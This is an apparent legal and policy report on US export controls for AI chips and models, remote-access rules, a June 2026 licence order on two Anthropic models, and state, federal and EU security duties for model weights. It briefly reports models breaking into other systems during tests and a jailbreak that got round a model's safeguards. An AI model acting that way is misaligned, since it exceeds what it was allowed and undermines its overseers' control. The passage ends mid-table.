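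The rule also covers some customers from outside embargoed countries. Holland & Knight gives the example of one that rents computing to train a model for a Chinese company. A chip seller may find this difficult to discover, since it would have to know what its customer's customer does for its own clients. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, provided the supplier reports the arrangement.

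#### Duties after delivery

A foreign data centre that starts providing restricted computing with chips it already has must first obtain BIS's authorisation, according to a separate analysis in National Law Review (2026). A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. WilmerHale add that the duty to obtain authorisation falls on whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them, and that BIS made no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Data centres that were already providing such computing on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

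These duties are extensive, but nearly all concern customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes licences, ownership checks, notices and reports, but mentions no standard for guards, network defences or the protection of weights. A foreign operator with no restricted customers could comply with section 744.24 without locking its server room.

### Does the rule cover data centres in the United States?

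The section does not cover chips installed in the United States, even though law firms describe it as applying to data centres "anywhere in the world" and its own text refers to "any destination worldwide". It restricts only exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). Other passages quoted by National Law Review support this reading. The note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center", and BIS's introduction to the rule refers to data centres outside the United States.

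Although manufacturers in Taiwan produce many of these chips, shipping them from Taiwan to Virginia is an import into the United States, not a reexport.

If a provider runs linked sites in Virginia and Malaysia, the computing in Virginia might count towards the 12 million TPP, because BIS's description of linked data centres has no obvious territorial limit. Even then, the licence requirement would apply to the chips going to Malaysia, and the provider could keep renting out the Virginia chips without a licence under this section.

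### Can BIS regulate remote access without a new law?

WilmerHale doubts that ECRA clearly supports every part of the rule. The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice to cloud providers. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought its existing powers were insufficient. Opponents can use both facts against the rule. The government may not have been united, since BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

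BIS's legal authority is clearest when chips are about to leave the country. If a seller in California ships 800 H100s to a data centre, knowing that the data centre will rent them to a Chinese company, the shipment is an ordinary export, and BIS has long restricted exports by end use. Its authority is less clear when the chips are already in Malaysia and a Chinese customer signs up later. No item moves, so BIS relies on the definition of a transfer (in-country), which includes a change of end use. The operator could argue that the end use has not changed, because it used the chips to run a cloud service before and still does.

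The requirement that existing providers obtain a licence within 90 days looks weakest of all. WilmerHale point out that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. A court might well uphold the rule for new shipments but reject parts of it for services already running.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this uncertainty by bringing remote access within ECRA. According to a congressional description quoted by WilmerHale, it would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to technologies such as AI chips. BIS would then no longer need to connect each rental to an earlier export. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

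The bill could also matter inside the United States. A Chinese company can rent a server in Virginia over the internet as easily as one in Malaysia, and a power based on who uses a chip could apply wherever the chip is. Whether the bill covered servers in Virginia would depend on how the final text defined access. Even if it did, it would let the government restrict which customers an operator serves, but would not by itself require the operator to protect its building or a developer's weights.

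### What foreign facilities have faced

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Condition | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a security review to receive chips without a licence for each shipment | Data centre VEU programme, October 2024 | Withdrawn in November 2026 |
| Obtain yearly outside certification, guard the site, vet staff and isolate model weights | AI Diffusion Rule, for VEUs | Withdrawn in November 2026; BIS never enforced it |
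| Obtain a licence to receive closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations | AI Diffusion Rule, ECCN 4E091 | Withdrawn in November 2026; BIS never enforced it |
| Describe physical security and customer checks, limit rented access and list certain remote users | China chip rule, January 2026 | In force |
| Be an approved recipient or obtain a licence | UAE rule, July 2026 | In force |
| Obtain a licence if a company from an embargoed country or Macau uses more than half of the computing capacity | § 744.23, as BIS reads it | In force; BIS says it has applied since 2023 |
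| Obtain a licence to provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP, and give chip sellers information about customers | § 744.24, November 2026 | In force |
| Comply with controls on remote access itself, without the need for an earlier export | Remote Access Security Act | Proposed |

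## Can export law protect a model that never leaves the United States?

The conditions still in force in December 2026 all concern chips. But for 18 days that June, the Commerce Department also applied export controls to two AI models that customers used over the internet. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States and only access to their abilities crosses the border.

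### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, an American AI developer, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is particularly good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic meant it for government bodies and selected companies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic had blocked it from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

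On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Anthropic needed one to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

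The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

The trigger was apparently a report, said to have come from Amazon, that someone could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public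 models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

In a second letter on 26 June, reported by Fortune (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The exemption covered the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained under the original order. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He based the withdrawal on BIS's assessment of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

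### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). ECRA's 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) concerns emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, and the EAR's 15 CFR 744.22(b) concerns items that might serve foreign military intelligence.

The ECRA provision expressly allows is-informed letters as a form of interim control, but the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*). Subsection (a) requires several departments to take part in identifying a technology, consider how controls would affect its development in the United States, and hold a public comment period. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether he had followed the required process and,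 if not, what allowed him to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. That answer works for section 744.22(b), which does not require interagency review. It is less convincing for section 4817, because Congress wrote that provision so that interim controls, too, apply to technology the government has already identified. The government could fairly argue that an interim control would be useless against an urgent threat if officials had to wait for public comments first, but that does not change how the provision is written.

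Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), a list of exceptions to the President's emergency economic powers. One of those exceptions, the Berman Amendment, protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that applies to economic sanctions but not to the EAR. But Commerce made the amendment relevant to its order by relying on section 4817. No court has decided whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

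By contrast, the military-intelligence ground has a simple procedure but a narrow scope. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may send a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to a military-intelligence use or user connected with particular countries. Its *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two further groups of countries. The users it lists include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Lutnick's order applied even to a programmer in Toronto, who falls well outside this scope. BIS also reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

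The government can defend the worldwide scope as a precaution, because a GRU officer could open an account through a front company in Canada and Anthropic had no reliable way to detect this. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. The precaution makes more sense for anonymous customers than for Anthropic's own employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted those employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

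Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and neither makes access to a model an export. The order therefore also depended on showing that someone who uses a model receives the model or some technology within it.

### Weights in an employee's hands

The case for treating access as an export is strongest when a foreign employee can open the weights themselves. A deemed export involves a release of technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, this can happen when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives it in an oral or written exchange. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review also concludes that access to weights is probably a release.

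A developer could still object that weights resemble object code, which software produces from the readable source code that programmers write. Machines run object code, but people can barely follow it, and weights are likewise numbers that a machine uses and people cannot read directly. The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, so a company can generally give a foreign employee a finished program in that form without making a deemed export.

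But besides running weights, engineers can adjust them, study them and build new models from them, which makes weights look like information needed for "development", one of the purposes in ECRA's definition of technology. BIS also classed closed weights as technology when it wrote the now rescinded ECCN 4E091. Giving the weights to a foreign engineer is therefore probably a release. Even so, without 4E091 or a new is-informed letter, no control written for model weights would require the developer to seek a licence.

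The argument does not apply to everyone who works for the developer. A foreign salesperson who uses the finished model through an ordinary chat window sees no more of the weights than a customer does.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

A customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. When BIS rewrote the definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing.

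BIS also addressed cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, the agency consistently held that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, and the opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests many lawmakers also thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

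The exclusion of object code further weakens the government's case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the source code. The exclusion is probably deliberate, because BIS wrote a separate definition of "export" for encryption software that does cover object code, including its transfer within the United States to a foreign embassy or affiliate.

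#### The government's best reply

The government's answer would probably begin with distillation, in which a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never obtains the original weights, but its model can acquire some of the same abilities. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, the government can argue that each answer releases a little of the technology.

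The argument that answering questions releases a model, because the answers can be used to distil it, has some force when a customer sends millions of carefully chosen questions. It is much weaker when a lawyer asks for help with a contract, because the possibility that somebody else might distil the model does not show that her exchange released it. The comparison with object code supports the same conclusion, since extracting source code from it is also possible but laborious. A licence requirement for bulk querying would fit the concern about distillation better than a ban on all foreign use.

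Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat the model's answers as technology. The EAR cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a user in another country, the reply would be an export of technology, and the government would not need to show that the user had received the model. This is the government's strongest argument, but it supports controls only on particular kinds of answers. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown note, did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone to develop, produce or use.

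ECRA's policy provisions also help the government a little. They direct the Bureau of Industry and Security and other agencies to regulate the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". A government lawyer could therefore argue that selling access by subscription should make no difference. But the phrase concerns the kind of transaction in which a release happens, so the government would still have to prove that a release took place.

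### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A lawsuit gave a court an early chance to decide these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The order had cut off the Canada-based members of its development team from Fable 5, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion said it could not recover the ground it lost to competitors during the shutdown. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

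Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also claimed that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was worried that the government could do the same to another developer.

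The case ended without a ruling because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). BIS can therefore still claim the power to send such letters, and a future recipient can still challenge it. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers had learned from the episode that BIS could restrict the release of their models.

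### Did the letter protect the weights?

Nothing in the reported text of the 12 June letter required Anthropic to guard its weights. The letter's central sentence required the company to get a licence before specified transactions. HEAL Security's account adds the types of movement that needed a licence, the website for applications, the penalties and how long the order would last. The account mentions no duty to encrypt the weights, limit the number of copies, watch for large outflows of data or vet American staff. Anthropic could have complied by denying access to every foreign person while leaving the weights on a poorly defended server in Virginia.

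The second letter is harder to assess. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. The standards may have covered protection of the weights, but because the dispute was about a jailbreak, they may equally have covered how the models responded to dangerous requests.

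#### What deemed-export law can do indirectly

A licence requirement for foreign persons gives a developer reasons to control access to its model weights. To avoid giving weights to an unlicensed foreign engineer, the developer has to know which employees are foreign persons and which systems hold the weights. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider internal controls based on users' nationality.

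Access logs would also help. A developer does not make a deemed export merely by leaving a folder open to a foreign employee, because potential access is not a release. If she opens the folder and inspects the weights, the developer probably has made one. A log can show whether that happened, and it may also help the company spot an intruder or a dishonest American employee.

But Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and would make it harder for American companies to recruit foreign talent. Nationality is also a crude test of trustworthiness. A permanent resident does not count as a foreign person, so he can open the weights without a licence even if the company knows little about him.

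BIS could bargain for more. A developer that needs a licence for its foreign customers and staff may agree to secure its American data centres in return, much as a chip buyer abroad accepts conditions on its building. The "protocols and standards" in the second letter show how such a bargain might begin. The bargain's legal basis would be weak if answering a prompt is not an export, because the developer would then need a licence only for foreign staff who handle the weights. A developer that let only American employees handle its weights could then refuse the terms.

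#### What it cannot do

An American engineer who copies the weights onto a drive and takes them home has stolen them, but has not exported them unless they go abroad or to a foreign person. If the engineer already plans to sell them to a foreign government, he or she may be liable under ECRA's bans on attempts and conspiracies, but those bans do not require the developer to check what its employees copy.

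A hacker in another country who downloads the weights from a server in Virginia sends them across the border, and violates the controls if the weights need a licence. The developer's liability is doubtful. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to "permit" a prohibited act, and a prosecutor might argue that a careless company permitted the theft. But "permit" appears in a list with "aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure" and "approve", most of which suggest knowing involvement, so a court would probably require more than a missed software update.

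If a developer sends a copy of a model's weights from Virginia to Texas and only US persons handle it, deemed-export law does not apply. The developer needs no licence, even if the weights travel unencrypted to a rented building with no guards. BIS could publish a general control on powerful models, perhaps through ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category that Mayer Brown suggests for the purpose. Every developer would then know which models need a licence for export, but sending a copy to Texas would still not count as an export.

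## Which security rules already bind American data centres and AI developers?

As of early December 2026, no federal rule sets security standards for a data centre merely because it holds thousands of advanced chips. A developer also generally needs no export licence to move its weights from Virginia to Texas. But it may have security duties for other reasons, such as selling to the government or offering its model in Europe. Some of these duties set a minimum standard, while others only require a company to publish its security practices.

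### Rules that come with a federal contract

The strictest American standards apply to companies that do business with the government. A cloud provider that wants to hold federal agencies' data normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, whose top tier BIS borrowed for its withdrawn rules on data centres abroad. According to Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), FedRAMP requires controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Outside assessors check that providers meet this minimum. But an authorisation covers only a particular service, so a provider can run an authorised service for the Treasury in one building and train a commercial model next door under much weaker security.

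Defence contractors have a similar duty under a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which requires them to protect sensitive but unclassified defence information on their systems and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that they comply. The programme began on 10 November 2025 with a phase in which contractors mostly assess themselves. The department has since paused it in that phase, according to its chief information officer (DoD CIO). Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a page run by a compliance software seller, dates the pause to about mid-July. Contractors must still protect the information, but wider use of outside assessors is on hold.

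Whether the clause applies also depends on what kind of information a contractor holds. A chatbot trained for the general public does not normally contain sensitive defence information, so a developer with a defence contract could keep the chatbot's weights on systems the clause does not cover.

Rules for classified work are tougher. A contractor that needs access to classified information must obtain clearances for its facility and the employees involved, limit foreign influence over the company, and run an insider-threat programme. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects the contractor. These rules address bribed employees and hostile states as well as ordinary hackers, but they apply only to classified information. A model that a company trains with its own money on public text is not normally classified, however capable it is.

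#### The Pentagon's new rule for AI

Congress came closest to a security standard for model weights in section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), from a database of AI laws, tells the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires and then to put it into procurement rules. (Section 1512, a companion provision, concerns AI used inside the department, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.)

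Section 1513 covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. It defines the technology to include weights, source code, training data and the details of training methods. The framework must deal with insiders, tampering, theft and counterfeit parts, and its requirements must be stricter where theft or tampering would do more harm. For the most capable systems, contractors would have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence and military command.

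The rule could extend well beyond the Pentagon's own copy of a model. If the department buys a model that the developer also sells to the public, both versions may run on identical weights, and a thief could steal them from whichever site has weaker defences. The definition covers "all associated components" in the development and deployment of an acquired system, which could include the commercial site where the developer trained it. But Congress told the department to tailor its requirements narrowly and to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. A contractor could use those instructions to argue that only the Pentagon's copy needs the strictest protection.

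Section 1513 does not bind contractors until the department changes its procurement rules or takes similar action. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Congress set no deadline for this, only for a progress report due on 16 June 2026, and that CMMC itself took years to go from statute to final rule. Even after the department acts, developers that neither sell to the Pentagon nor host AI for it will have no duties under this section.

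### Foreign owners and foreign equipment

A company without federal customers can still face security conditions if it takes foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review some smaller stakes in companies that develop sensitive technology, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. If the committee has security concerns about a deal, the parties may have to sign an agreement that restricts who can enter a site or see its data, and lets outside monitors check compliance.

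Such an agreement is the nearest domestic equivalent to a conditional export licence, because the government can withhold something the parties want. But the committee negotiates the terms deal by deal and has published no minimum requirements for AI data centres. It does not review deals with only American investors. It also generally does not review a foreign company's plan to build a new site instead of buying an existing business, unless the land is near a military base or another sensitive place. Texas partly covers that case with a 2025 law barring companies headquartered in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia from acquiring most real estate in the state.

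Rules on equipment are narrower still. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment it considers a national security risk, and it refuses to authorise new models of that equipment for sale. Wiley Rein mentions the list as one way agencies are banning foreign-made equipment used in data centres. The list restricts what operators can buy, but it generally does not make private operators remove equipment they have already installed. A separate 2018 law stops federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei or ZTE, so it affects only companies that want government business.

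One federal security standard applies even without a contract or an investment review. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted deals that give people or companies linked to China and five other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. A company that hires such a person or supplier for work involving that data must follow requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A developer that trains on health records might be covered, but it would have to protect only the records, not the model weights.

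### Telling the government, and suing the thief

No federal law in force requires every AI developer to report the theft of its weights. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules require listed companies, but not private ones, to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. The broader Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in 2022, will give covered companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA. That duty depends on CISA's final regulations, and companies were still preparing for them in late September 2026.

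The law gives a developer more help against someone who steals its model weights. Closed weights can qualify as a trade secret because they are valuable and competitors do not have them. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court.

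Trade secret law protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. This gives developers a reason to use passwords, confidentiality agreements and access limits, since a careless developer may lose its case. But no official checks these measures in advance, and the only penalty for neglecting them is a weaker claim after a theft. The standard is also far below what would stop a foreign intelligence service, so a court might accept ordinary corporate security as reasonable even though a state broke through it easily. If the thief is in a country that will not cooperate, winning a judgment does not recover the weights.

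### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than Congress by including model-weight security in laws that apply even to developers without government contracts. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

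A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. One of ten required topics is the security of "unreleased model weights". The developer must explain how it stops hackers and its own employees from altering or transferring them without permission. The act does not define "unreleased", but the sensible reading includes the weights of a closed model that customers use online, since the developer offers the service without releasing the weights.

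SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security practices and follow them, but it sets no minimum standard, so a developer that promises little can comply with weak security. A developer may also redact its framework to protect its cybersecurity, because a detailed public account of its defences would help an attacker. It must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Even so, the redactions may leave outsiders unable to judge the practices the law requires the developer to describe.

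The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the penalty provision applies only to large ones.

#### When a theft counts as an incident

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and uses it for research, the developer does not have to report the theft to the state. It would have to report the harm if the stolen model later caused a catastrophe, but by then a report would do little to help contain the theft.

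The act's whistleblower section uses a broader definition, which also covers weight theft that damages property. An employee whose job is to manage the risk of such a theft can therefore be protected for raising serious concerns, even though the company would have no duty to report the theft itself.

#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 called for a protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Courts could have clarified what "reasonable" meant over time. The legislature then amended the act to match California's law, and the two laws now require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's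 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's law gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours, and carries somewhat higher penalties, with a maximum that rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large frontier developers must also file a statement every two years with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and privately held ones must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. The office can write further rules, and Morrison Foerster says it may impose extra reporting and publication requirements. The firm does not mention a power to set security standards.

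New York's frontier AI law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts companies that only host other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A data centre owner can therefore hold a developer's most valuable weights without counting as a frontier developer.

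#### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act's framework requirements, which include security for unreleased weights, start a year later. From then on, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets them. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

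The audit would make it harder for a company to publish a security policy and then ignore it, but the auditor checks the company against its own framework rather than a state standard. The act requires auditors to have competence in "frontier model safety", which need not include experience of keeping foreign spies out of a data centre. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive a redacted report, while the developer keeps the full one. If the developer has redacted the pages on weight security, officials may learn only that an auditor found its practices satisfactory.

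As in New York, the duties in Illinois depend on a link with the state, but it is enough for part of a developer's activity to take place there, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A developer that sells a model across the United States will therefore usually be subject to all three laws.

### How European law reaches an American server

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies outside Europe if they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers of the most capable models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The act does not limit the infrastructure to Europe, so the duty can extend to a training site in Texas,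 although it falls on the developer and not on the building's owner.

This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, far more than any of the three states could seek for a single violation.

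"Adequate" is vague, so the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance. A developer that signs must name the kinds of attacker its defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The code lists measures such as encrypting the weights, recording every device that stores them and restricting physical access. A developer can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both still have to comply with the act for models they offer in Europe.

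The code is much stricter about theft of weights than the state laws are. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt.

European officials can demand documents and evaluate a model, but they will have trouble checking the security of an American data centre because they have no right to enter it. A developer can also avoid the duty by keeping a model off the European market, which matters most for models that it uses only internally.

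### What companies have promised

#### The June executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 does not require developers to secure anything, though it declares a policy of protecting American ingenuity from "theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of the order concerns government systems, which agencies must harden against AI-enabled attacks (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

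For developers, the order offers a voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access, and does not cover how the developer protects its own copy of the model.

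The order also states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Bills described by King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) and MeriTalk would make government access compulsory. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary arrangement, but on 9 September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Any security terms for developers in the unpublished version apply only to those who take part.

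#### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. Each company agreed that firms training and deploying leading models should have internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all of these.

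The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended. Companies are to monitor dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity and biology, and make sure their models do not break into other systems, as had happened several times during tests. None of the reported commitments mentions stopping people from breaking in and stealing the models. An auditor might look at weight security anyway, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor.

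The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and could include model weight security in them later. Some of the biggest data centre owners would be absent from those talks. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

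#### The developers' own policies

Developers have made more specific promises about weights elsewhere. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. Several then wrote safety policies that call for stronger security as models become more capable. Google DeepMind's policy links some dangerous abilities to levels on RAND's five-level security scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It aimed these protections mainly at attackers without the resources of a state.

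Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind that announcement, which shows how much these promises depend on the company that makes them. SB 53 now gives such promises some legal force. If a large developer includes the two-person rule in its published framework and then ignores it, California can seek a penalty. But the developer can drop the rule if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law may discourage precise promises, because violations of a two-person rule are easier to detect than violations of a promise to maintain "appropriate access controls".

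NIST is drafting guidance, SP 800-239, for the computing side of AI data centres. It is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein expect that federal contracts may eventually require it, as they have with earlier NIST publications.

### A training site in Texas

Take a privately owned 100-megawatt data centre in Texas with American investors and no federal customers. The owner rents all of it to an American AI developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which also has no federal customers and trains its own models there. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site can run:

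100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67,000 H100s

The chips have a total TPP of about 1.06 billion. That is 88 times the computing power that a data centre in Malaysia could offer to Chinese companies without needing a licence under BIS's new remote access rule. At 40 per cent of their full 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 44 days, so the tenant can train a model large enough for the state laws to apply.

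The table shows which rules apply to this site.

| Rule | Who must comply | Minimum standard? | Who checks | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Cloud providers that hold federal data | Yes | Outside assessors and agencies | No |
| Defence contract clause and CMMC | Contractors with sensitive defence information | Yes | Mostly the contractors, during the pause | No |
| Classified-facility rules | Contractors with access to classified information | Yes | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | No |
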